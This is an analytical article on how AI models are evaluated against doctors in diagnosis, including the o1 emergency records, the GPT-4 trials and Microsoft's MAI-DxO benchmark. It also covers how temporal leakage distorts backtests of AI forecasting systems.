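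Another of the six experiments came closer to what Panthagani wants. In 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses a doctor "cannot miss" that the models and doctors listed from the first information about the patient. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training.

### Why the lead narrowed

o1's lead over the first physician fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Li argues that the model's advantage is concentrated where information is sparse, and that no decision in an emergency room depends on the triage list alone. Brodeur and colleagues describe the same pattern in the preprint but stress that triage is when doctors have the least information and the most urgency.

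The narrowing of o1's lead may be partly chance. Li notes that the lead over the first physician was not statistically significant at admission, but that doesn't show that the lead had changed. The change was about 9 points, with a standard error of roughly 10 if the answers were independent.

There was also less room for a lead at admission, because everyone got more cases right. Comparing misses accounts for this. At triage, o1 missed 25 patients and the second physician missed 38, so o1 had about two-thirds as many misses. At admission, o1 missed 14 and the second physician missed 23, a ratio slightly under two-thirds. By this measure, o1's lead over the second physician didn't narrow, but its lead over the first did, from 25 misses against 34 to 14 against 16.

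The content of the notes is another possible explanation. By admission, the record included the treating doctors' own assessments and plans. If a note already listed pneumonia as the probable diagnosis, any careful reader could copy it, which would bring everyone's scores closer together. Panthagani's point about specialties could also matter. Internists regularly diagnose patients at admission but not at triage, so the work at admission may have been more familiar to them.

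The researchers could test these explanations by removing the treating doctors' assessments from the notes and adding emergency doctors to the comparison. If the lead still shrank as facts accumulated, Li's interpretation would be much stronger.

### Cases the model might have seen

The emergency records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen them in training. o1-preview could more plausibly have recalled whole cases in another experiment, which used 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2021 and September 2024. It included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of them. Its pre-training data ended in October 2023, so Brodeur and colleagues compared its results on cases published before and after that date.

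The model scored 79.8% on the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% on the later ones (25 of 34), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59). The 95% range for the 6-point difference runs from about −10 to 23 points. This makes it unlikely that most of the model's score came from memorised cases, but memory could still have added 10 or even 20 points on the older ones. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, reached a similar conclusion and said that only a prospective study, which tests the model on future patients, could avoid this problem.

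A third experiment used six unpublished cases from a set that researchers have kept private since the 1990s so they can keep using it for tests. o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for physicians who could use conventional resources such as Google. After adjusting for differences between cases and participants, the estimated lead was 20.2 points, with a 95% range from −0.4 to 40.9.

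This lead was not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that the lead disappears when o1-preview cannot recall the case. The best estimate is still a large lead, and a 40-point lead fits the data about as well as no lead. Six cases are also too few to represent medicine as a whole. If o1-preview happened to know a lot about two of the diseases, that would affect a third of the test.

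The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already tested GPT-4, an older model, on the same six cases. Working alone, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. This smaller lead was significant (p = 0.03), probably in part because GPT-4 answered each case three times and o1-preview only once. GPT-4's lead is better evidence than o1-preview's that a model can outscore doctors on cases it has never seen, although GPT-4 could have recalled facts about the diseases.

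### Doctors with references and with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would help doctors. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to two groups of 25 and gave them an hour to work through up to six cases. Both groups could use their usual references, including Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed up to three next steps.

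The median score was 76% for the group with GPT-4 and 74% for the group without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Both groups could look things up, so a ban on references can't explain the model's lead. The trial doesn't show how much the references helped, because no group had to work without them.

The trial does show that people don't always benefit from access to a good source. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived used the model, which could have supplied much better answers than they gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed: poor prompts, attachment to a first impression, and dismissal of correct suggestions. The trial tested none of them. The review also notes that the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit remains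 possible. The gap between the assisted physicians and the model led other researchers to build a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration, which they tested in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025).

The answer format may also have lowered the physicians' scores. They spent about nine minutes on each case and had to type the evidence for and against three diagnoses. A physician might notice that a normal temperature counts against an infection but not bother to write it down. The model writes quickly, so time pressure is less likely to make it omit such details. Scoring only the final diagnosis would reduce this problem. The trial found no clear difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 on that measure either.

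A second trial, on treatment and testing decisions, had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians worked on five cases. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those with only conventional resources 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it.

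Wei Xing, a mathematician quoted by Science Media Centre, suggested that doctors may have unconsciously deferred to GPT-4, since doctors using it did no better than GPT-4 alone. But two groups can have the same average while giving different answers, so a better test would be to compare each doctor's answer with what GPT-4 had told them.

This trial also marked some questions as factual recall, such as which risk factors make a lung nodule more likely to be cancer. If GPT-4 had mainly supplied facts, it should have helped most with these. The estimated benefit was 9.6 points for recall questions and 6.1 for management decisions, but the range for recall was −3.1 to 22.3. The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped more with facts or with judgement.

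### Long answers and old scores

The most quoted figure in the *Science* paper comes from the five cases in this second trial. Brodeur and colleagues gave the cases to o1-preview, which scored 89%, compared with 34% for the earlier physicians with conventional resources. (The preprint gives the model's score as 86%.) *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the trial report, explains that the scoring guide gave points for every reasonable answer, so a score of 40%, for example, was neither a pass nor a fail.

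Li objects that this kind of scoring rewards long lists. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who orders the three most useful tests will score lower than a model that lists everything. The journal cases had a separate scoring scale. In one of them, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

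The trial's scoring guide did limit some of this. In an example that Goh and colleagues published, a woman has short episodes of irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. A list of further tests, however long, can earn at most three of the first question's four points. Still, longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may remove too much, because a physician with more useful ideas also needs more words to write them down.

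At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 18,000 extra characters per case, or 3,000 words, to gain 55 points through length alone. The rate comes mostly from physicians' answers and may not hold for a model that packs many items into each line. The estimate suggests that length explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The objection is weaker for the emergency patients, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses, and it doesn't apply to an experiment in which the answer was a single number. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the chance of disease before and after a test and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians. The model was much closer in a breast cancer case, where the correct chance after a positive test was 3–9%. It said 2.8%, while the median clinician said 50%. It was slightly further off for a urinary infection, where the correct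 figure was at most 8.3%. It said 90%, while the clinicians said 80%. Recall may have helped with its breast cancer answer, because published studies report how common the disease is.

Li's other objection is that five of the six experiments took the human scores from earlier studies. In the treatment comparison, the physicians and o1-preview answered the same cases, but different graders marked their answers. The new pair of graders marked only o1-preview's answers, with no human answers mixed in to keep them blind to the source. If they were more generous than the earlier graders, that could have widened the gap. The researchers could check this with little effort by mixing the old physicians' answers with the model's, removing obvious signs of who wrote them, and asking one group of graders to mark them all.

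Adam Rodman, another senior author, described the study fairly modestly in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He said its basic claim was that the models' diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data and is not just a product of artificial test cases. The emergency experiment supports that claim fairly well, though its data came from a single hospital. His answer doesn't resolve the problems with the 89% versus 34% comparison, which used written test cases and graders from different studies. Li regards the emergency experiment as the paper's best evidence.

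### Scans with and without the patient's history

Studies of medical images can vary the information more directly, because researchers can show a doctor the same picture with or without the patient's history. In *Man against machine*, Haenssle and colleagues (2018) asked 58 dermatologists to judge 100 magnified pictures of skin lesions, then repeated the test four weeks later with clinical details and close-up photographs. The share of harmless lesions that the dermatologists correctly identified rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. A neural network given only the magnified pictures reached 82.5% when set to catch as many melanomas as the dermatologists had in the first round. The extra information closed part of the gap, although seeing the pictures a second time may also have helped.

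Earlier scans made a larger difference in Ardila and colleagues' (2019) lung cancer study, *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning on low-dose chest computed tomography*. When no earlier scan was available, the AI system produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than six radiologists. When one was available, the system and the radiologists did about equally well. An earlier scan can show whether a spot has grown, so a test without one removes evidence that radiologists would use in practice. The comparison that included earlier scans is therefore more relevant to hospitals that keep them.

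A trial of AI in patient care can be useful without showing whether doctors or software perform better. Gommers and colleagues reported one in *The Lancet* in January 2026, involving about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden. In one group, radiologists read the mammograms with help from AI, which also sorted them by risk so that most needed only one reader. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the first group and 73.8% in the second, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the other. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

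Radiologists made the final decisions in both groups, so the trial doesn't show whether the software reads a mammogram better than they do. The software may have found cancers they would have missed, or helped by directing their attention to the riskiest images. Either would benefit patients. To find out which happened, researchers would need to have the software and the radiologists read the same mammograms separately, with the same access to earlier images.

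## Diagnosis when information must be gathered

Radiologists in the Swedish trial read mammograms that had already been taken, and o1 received the records of emergency patients whom hospital staff had already questioned. Anyone who starts from a prepared case skips deciding what to find out, which is a large part of diagnosis. The person who wrote up the case may also have picked out the facts that matter, as a nurse does when noting that a patient looks grey and sweaty.

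A study by Arya Rao and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), suggests that language models depend a good deal on this help. The researchers revealed 29 standard cases to 21 models in stages. With complete information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Medical Economics. But they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the two figures aren't directly comparable because a list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer can. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* adds that the team switched off web search and reasoning, and couldn't rule out that the models had seen the cases before.

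### A simulated patient and laboratory

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, in which the solver must collect the evidence. The benchmark is built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. These are difficult teaching cases that often took several specialists to solve. The solver first sees two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils hadn't improved with antibiotics. The solver can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

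A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file, including the answer. It releases a finding only on request and turns down vague requests such as "blood work". In early trials, doctors and models often asked for information that the published case didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but this gave them a clue that the original doctors had not followed the same line of thought. The team therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

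A second language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 means that treatment would be largely the same, and counts as correct. The judge was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best system in the study and might have favoured its own way of phrasing a diagnosis. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

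The benchmark also adds up the cost of the investigation, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test from an American health system's price list. This discourages solvers from ordering every test.

One case shows how much the gatekeeper has to make up. Nori and colleagues ran their system on the case the same day the journal published it. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The system asked 15 questions and at first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. A normal blood test made that less likely, so the system ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the legs and a genetic test, and correctly diagnosed Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain immune cells. The gatekeeper had invented 12 of its 21 answers, including the results of the blood test, biopsy and X-rays, but the genetic result was real.

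The invented X-rays showed the pattern that the system had just named as typical of Erdheim–Chester disease. A gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis tends to invent textbook results, while real patients often have ambiguous ones. Doctors and models used the same gatekeeper, but tidy results help a solver more if they remember the textbook description of a rare disease. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers for leaks and premature hints and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but they were not looking for results that were too neat.

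### Twenty per cent against eighty

The team recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a harness in which one language model plays five roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and challenging the leading theory.

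| Solver | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best doctor reached 41%. On average, doctors spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

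The doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores in the table cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set, so this mismatch doesn't explain the gap. MAI-DxO with o3 got 47 of the 56 right (83.9%), which is 64 percentage points above the average doctor and too large a gap to plausibly be due to chance.

Another difference was that doctors made one request at a time, while the models could send several at once. When Nori and colleagues made MAI-DxO work one request at a time on the same 56 cases, its accuracy didn't change and its costs fell.

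Doctors and models had access to the same facts, but each received only what it requested, so they ended up with different information. Asking better questions could therefore give either side an advantage, unlike in a matched-input comparison, and the benchmark is partly meant to test this. More expensive testing doesn't explain the lead, since MAI-DxO with a limited budget spent less than the doctors and still scored 79.9%. But a flat $300 covers all the questions in one visit, so we can't tell from cost who asked better ones.

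### The ban on looking things up

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The researchers imposed this rule mainly because the cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might have found the journal's report and the diagnosis. Search engines also display AI-written summaries, so a doctor's score could have partly reflected a language model's abilities. King and Nori (2025) say in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the doctors also worked without colleagues or textbooks, "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

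Critics objected that doctors don't practise this way. Doctors who encounter a disease they have never seen look it up or call a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede this in their discussion of the study's limits.

Like the doctors, the models couldn't look anything up. They could only question the gatekeeper and order tests. But this restriction hurt the doctors far more, because the models still had whatever they had stored in training, while a family doctor may not have thought about Erdheim–Chester disease since medical school. It is also unclear what "raw" performance would mean for a model, which couldn't diagnose anything without the text it was trained on.

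No rule about references works well with published cases. If doctors are allowed to search, some may find the answer and copy it, but if they aren't, the test compares one person's memory with what a model has retained from a large body of text.

A model might also have memorised the cases themselves. The 56 most recent cases were a check on this, because most of them came out after the models' training cut-offs, and the developers didn't run MAI-DxO on them until its design was final. Its accuracy didn't drop on these cases, so memorised case reports are unlikely to explain much of its score. They could still have helped a little if the recent cases were easier. Doctors' scores could have been used to correct for difficulty, but no doctor attempted any of the 248 older cases. The check also can't detect recall of medical facts, the kind of recall that the ban on references makes so unequal.

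### What references added

The version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026 includes doctors who could look things up. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports results on the journal's cases of 22% for generalists without references, 36% for doctors with textbooks and internet search, and 83% for MAI-DxO.

References therefore narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, a reduction of 23%, assuming that the two sets of doctors were equally skilled. Some of those 14 points may have come from doctors who found the published case. But this can't have happened very often, because a doctor who found it would presumably have given the right answer, and 64% of the answers were wrong.

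The choice of condition also changed the accuracy figure in news coverage. The Korean report says the system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is the comparison with doctors who had no references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) says "more than twice as accurate", which fits the comparison with doctors who had references. The second figure is more useful to a patient, whose doctor will normally have an internet connection.

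The remaining 47 points still can't be credited to reasoning alone. A doctor may not know what to search for, like the non-experts who took GPQA with full web access. But a model that has read about thousands of diseases can match the symptoms to one of them without knowing its name first.

The gap was smaller for less unusual cases. In a second test, based on American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Hospital records are less likely than famous teaching cases to appear in training data, so recall of whole cases probably contributes less to this 33-point lead.

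### One doctor against a panel

In the MAI-DxO experiments, each doctor worked alone, while the system simulated a panel by having one model play five roles. The roles can't add the knowledge of five people, but they make the model reconsider its first idea. One patient in the 2025 study had been admitted for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. Working without the panel, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked early whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

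On average, though, the panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain, although it cut costs by 40%. Even without the panel, o3 scored nearly 59 points higher than the average doctor, so the panel can't be the main reason for the gap.

The effect of the panel varies between models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that MAI-DxO raised GPT-5.5's score on the difficult cases from 72% to almost 87%, at a slightly lower cost. The weights were the same in both runs, so the gain must have come from asking for better evidence or from weighing it more carefully. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

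The breadth of the cases disadvantages the physicians more than the lack of a panel does. King and Nori write that no single physician can cover everything in the journal's series, and they count it as an advantage of AI that a model can. That is a fair conclusion about a single doctor, but a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and the study had no oncologists. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

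Even generalists might do much better as a group. By the pass@k formula, if five doctors each had a 20% chance of solving a case, at least one would solve it 67% of the time, but that is optimistic for the same reasons as with a model's repeated attempts. The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses, or nearly 14 per case, so the researchers could get a better estimate by drawing random groups of five and counting how often the group's most common answer was correct. A real panel could also share its questions and test results, which this calculation leaves out.

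### Asking and interpreting

A doctor can fail one of these cases by not asking for the decisive fact or by not understanding it. The 2025 study includes two restricted versions of MAI-DxO that help separate these two kinds of failure for the AI. In the "instant answer" version, the system must give a diagnosis from the opening sentences alone. In the "question only" version, it can ask about symptoms, history and examination but can't order tests.

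The instant-answer score measures how far the model gets with its stored knowledge and the clues in the opening, which can be considerable. One opening mentions a hospital in Argentina and an unusually high hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A neutral summary might have left out both. The improvement from the instant-answer version to the question-only version measures what the patient's history contributes, and the further improvement in the full version measures what the tests contribute.

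MAI-DxO's accuracy fell as the researchers tightened its budget, so the information it gathered mattered. The last tests mattered much less than the earlier ones, since cutting average spending from $4,735 to $2,396 lowered accuracy by only two points. Among models working alone, those that ordered few tests scored 30–50% and those that ordered many scored 70–79%. This difference overstates the value of testing because the models that ordered more tests were often stronger.

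No doctors worked under the same restrictions. Doctors' instant-answer score would be useful, because a large gap between them and the AI at that stage would have to come from stored knowledge or better use of the opening clues, not from the AI's questions.

Researchers can also have one party make diagnoses from the other's transcripts. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google did this in a 2025 study of AMIE, a system designed for medical conversations. Actors playing patients chatted by text with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, and AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate. The team then had AMIE write lists from the doctors' conversations, and these were about as accurate as the lists from its own. So AMIE's lead came mainly from interpreting the answers (which includes remembering diseases that fit them) rather than from asking better questions. Having doctors make diagnoses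 from AMIE's conversations would show whether its questions brought out information they had missed.

### People who leave things out

The gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark answers direct questions accurately and in clinical language. Real patients forget, misunderstand, and may withhold relevant facts, such as having drunk hand sanitiser. Studies with less cooperative sources of information suggest that this makes a large difference.

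In CRAFT-MD, a test that Shreya Johri and colleagues published in 2025, one language model plays a patient and another asks the questions. They also gave the second model the same cases as finished summaries. All four models they tested, including GPT-4, diagnosed less accurately after a conversation than from a summary. The underlying facts were the same, so the drop in accuracy measures the effect of having to gather them. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

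Andrew Bean and colleagues replaced the simulated patient with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Some left important details out of what they told the model, and others didn't take up a correct suggestion.

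The model's medical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the loss of some 60 points came from the exchange between person and model. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients didn't predict these failures, so there is reason to doubt that the 83% accuracy with Microsoft's gatekeeper would carry over to a clinic. Doctors would also lose accuracy with real patients, but they have practice in noticing when a patient's story doesn't make sense, and they can examine the patient.

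Google has tested AMIE with real patients, in a study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Doctors supervised its conversations live during urgent care visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Microsoft plans a larger study with the same hospital. According to Сизов, patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This should be much better evidence than the simulation, which, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, did not establish patient outcomes.

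The order of the conversations will matter in Microsoft's study. Someone who has just told a nurse and a doctor about a stomach pain will describe it more clearly the third time, and may repeat what the doctor said about it. If MAI-DxO always comes last, it will receive a case that the nurse and doctor have partly prepared. The researchers could avoid this by choosing at random who talks to the patient first, as long as the patient can safely wait.

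### Unpublished cases, specialists and references

Unpublished cases would remove the reason for the search ban, because searching wouldn't turn up the answers. A hospital could collect its difficult admissions from the past few months, remove the patients' names and determine each diagnosis from later results. Doctors and models could then both search the web and medical databases. The researchers would have to block AI-written summaries for the doctors or treat doctors with AI as a separate group.

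Adding specialists is hard because the choice of specialist can give away part of the answer. A kidney specialist who receives a case knows that the kidneys are probably involved. A better design would let a generalist decide whom to consult and would charge a fee for each consultation, as the benchmark already does for tests. The model could consult the same specialists at the same price, or work alone in one condition and with them in another.

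The set should also include ordinary patients. None of the 304 patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. A solver that suspects a rare disease in every patient with common symptoms would do well on their benchmark but cause many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

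## Forecasting past and future events

Questions about the future avoid the dilemma over searching that published medical cases create. Nobody can remember or look up the winner of an election that hasn't taken place, so people and AI systems can both read whatever they like before answering. But it can take months to find out who was right, so many researchers have tested models on past events, whose outcomes are already online.

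### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the most common measure of its accuracy is the Brier score. The score for one question is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the mean over all questions, and lower is better.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a strike will end this month, a 30% chance that a minister will resign and a 60% chance of rain on Friday. The strike ends, the minister stays and Friday is dry. The mean is

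[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.163

Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Confident mistakes are expensive, since a forecast of 95% for something that doesn't happen costs 0.90.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, without knowing which ones will. A score of 0.05 would be excellent on close elections, but on that list it is slightly worse than answering 5% every time. Brier scores can therefore be compared only if the forecasters answered the same questions or the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

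### How the future gets into a backtest

A backtest tests forecasting on events whose outcomes the researchers already know. They pick a past date, give the model only information from before that date, and ask it what happened next. They can score the answers immediately, so a developer can test a new version of a system the same day.

People can't take a backtest because, as FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out, a trader can't forget Brexit in order to say what they would have done before it. The human forecasts in the comparison must therefore be ones that people recorded at the time, without knowing the outcome. The model might have later information, including the outcome itself (temporal leakage), that the human forecasters could not have had.

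Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this happens. The model may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome, because published training cut-offs are only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a published cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

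Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not reliable. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* tests for knowledge from training by asking questions that can't be answered from the supplied material, such as who won an election, given the candidates' biographies. A model that does better than the biographies allow has presumably learned the result in training. The paper found evidence of this, and prompts had limited success in preventing it.

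Search ranking can also reveal hints about later events, even if every page is old. A search for pages about "jan 6" from before 2020 returned results about American politics, because the search engine's ranking reflects what the date came to mean in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before the pandemic prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology.

The choice of questions can give away an answer without any search. For example, a backtest in 2025 could include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because the outcome is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet, and a model can deduce from the year of the test that the answer is "no". Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular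 block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset containing this question right by exploiting such shortcuts.

The most common worry for systems that search is that web pages may have been updated since they were published. In one case, a forecasting site opened a question on 11 November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A researcher running a backtest limits Google results to pages from before that day. One result is a 2016 article that contains nothing about later events, but the website has since added a box of related stories to the page, and one of them mentions a launch in December 2023. The software copies all the text on the page, including the box, and passes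 it to the model, which can then answer "yes" with near certainty. Checking the article's date would not catch this leak, because the date is correct.

### An audit of date-filtered search

The missile case comes from *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, in which El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often such leaks occur. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and set the search filter to the day each question opened. Google returned about 100 pages per question, and DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each page from 0 (no relevant information from after the date) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

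| Questions with at least one page that contains | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major leakage (rated 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| The answer (rated 4) | 41% | 55% |

Pages returned for older questions were more likely to contain later information, because they had had more time to change. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained it, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

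These percentages could be somewhat too high. Two people checked 134 pages, and the model's ratings matched theirs on 76% of them (counting 0 and 1 as the same rating), with most disagreements between neighbouring ratings. That is respectable for single pages, but one wrongly rated page is enough to make a question count as leaky. If the model gave the top rating to only one clean page in 200, about 39% of questions with 100 clean pages would appear to have a page that reveals the answer.

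A second experiment suggests that most of the leaks were real. El Lahib and colleagues gave the same model different sets of pages from Google and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cut-off.

| Pages the model received | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only, about 74 per question | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Pages with major leakage, about 5 per question | 0.108 | 0.014 |

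The leaky pages more than halved the mean score. But all 93 questions were chosen because at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller. If 41% of questions improve by 0.134 points and the rest don't change, the average improves by about 0.055. A real system would also retrieve the leaky pages alongside dozens of clean ones and might overlook them. On the other hand, the calculation ignores major leaks on the remaining questions. Even half of 0.055 would be a serious error, because the scores of the leading models and the best human forecasters have recently differed by less than 0.02.

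The clean pages barely helped, which could mean that much of what search seems to add in a backtest is leakage. But gpt-oss-120b is not one of the strongest models, and removing every page with later information may have removed some of the best sources, since people tend to keep useful pages up to date.

### Saving the web in advance

A backtest can avoid updated pages by using copies saved before the outcome was known. While a question is still open, FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, sends out software agents to collect everything they can find about it. They typically save 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. Later, a model without internet access searches this collection as if it were the web. The company's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and its second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages.

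This largely solves the problem of later edits, but not the problem of ranking. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's published system still used live Google results to decide which saved pages came first. The collection also contains only what the agents searched for. A better forecaster who thought to check, say, shipping insurance rates would find nothing and get no credit for the idea.

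Restricting a model to saved pages also doesn't remove what it learned in training, so a question set becomes less useful with each new generation of models. FutureSearch says the training cut-offs of the models it would want to use are mostly less than a year old, which leaves only a few months of events to test them on.

Some researchers use a second model to remove pages that mention later events. Paleka and colleagues object that this can make the test too easy. A removed page may have pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated, and a forecaster at the time would have had to recognize that it was misleading.

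Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tried to train models to predict without using information from after a cut-off date. The models list dated pieces of evidence before predicting. Training first penalises any evidence from after the cut-off, and rewards accuracy only when a whole group of answers contains none. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% across tasks such as ranking shares and predicting court decisions. But the method counts only the evidence that a model cites. A model that has memorised which company did well could still cite older facts that favour that company.

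### The claims of 2024

In 2024, several teams reported that language models could rival human forecasters. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and made forecasts close to the crowd's on forecasting websites. Long Phan and colleagues called their paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Both teams backtested with date-restricted search, the method that El Lahib and colleagues later audited.

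Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset could be answered without forecasting. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The dataset included only questions settled by January 2024, and only a "yes" could have been settled that early, so the answer had to be "yes". The researchers also warned that a system could find the human forecasts, because people had often been betting publicly on a question for months. A model that copies those forecasts will match the crowd, however well or badly it would forecast alone.

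They acknowledge having no proof that these flaws raised the published scores. Live contests provide better evidence. Metaculus's professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots in the third quarter of 2024 and again in the first half of 2025. These results rule out superhuman forecasting by those bots, but they don't strictly refute the claims of 2024, because the professionals are much better than the average user of a forecasting site.

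### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The other half are "dataset questions" that software generates from regularly updated figures, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes.

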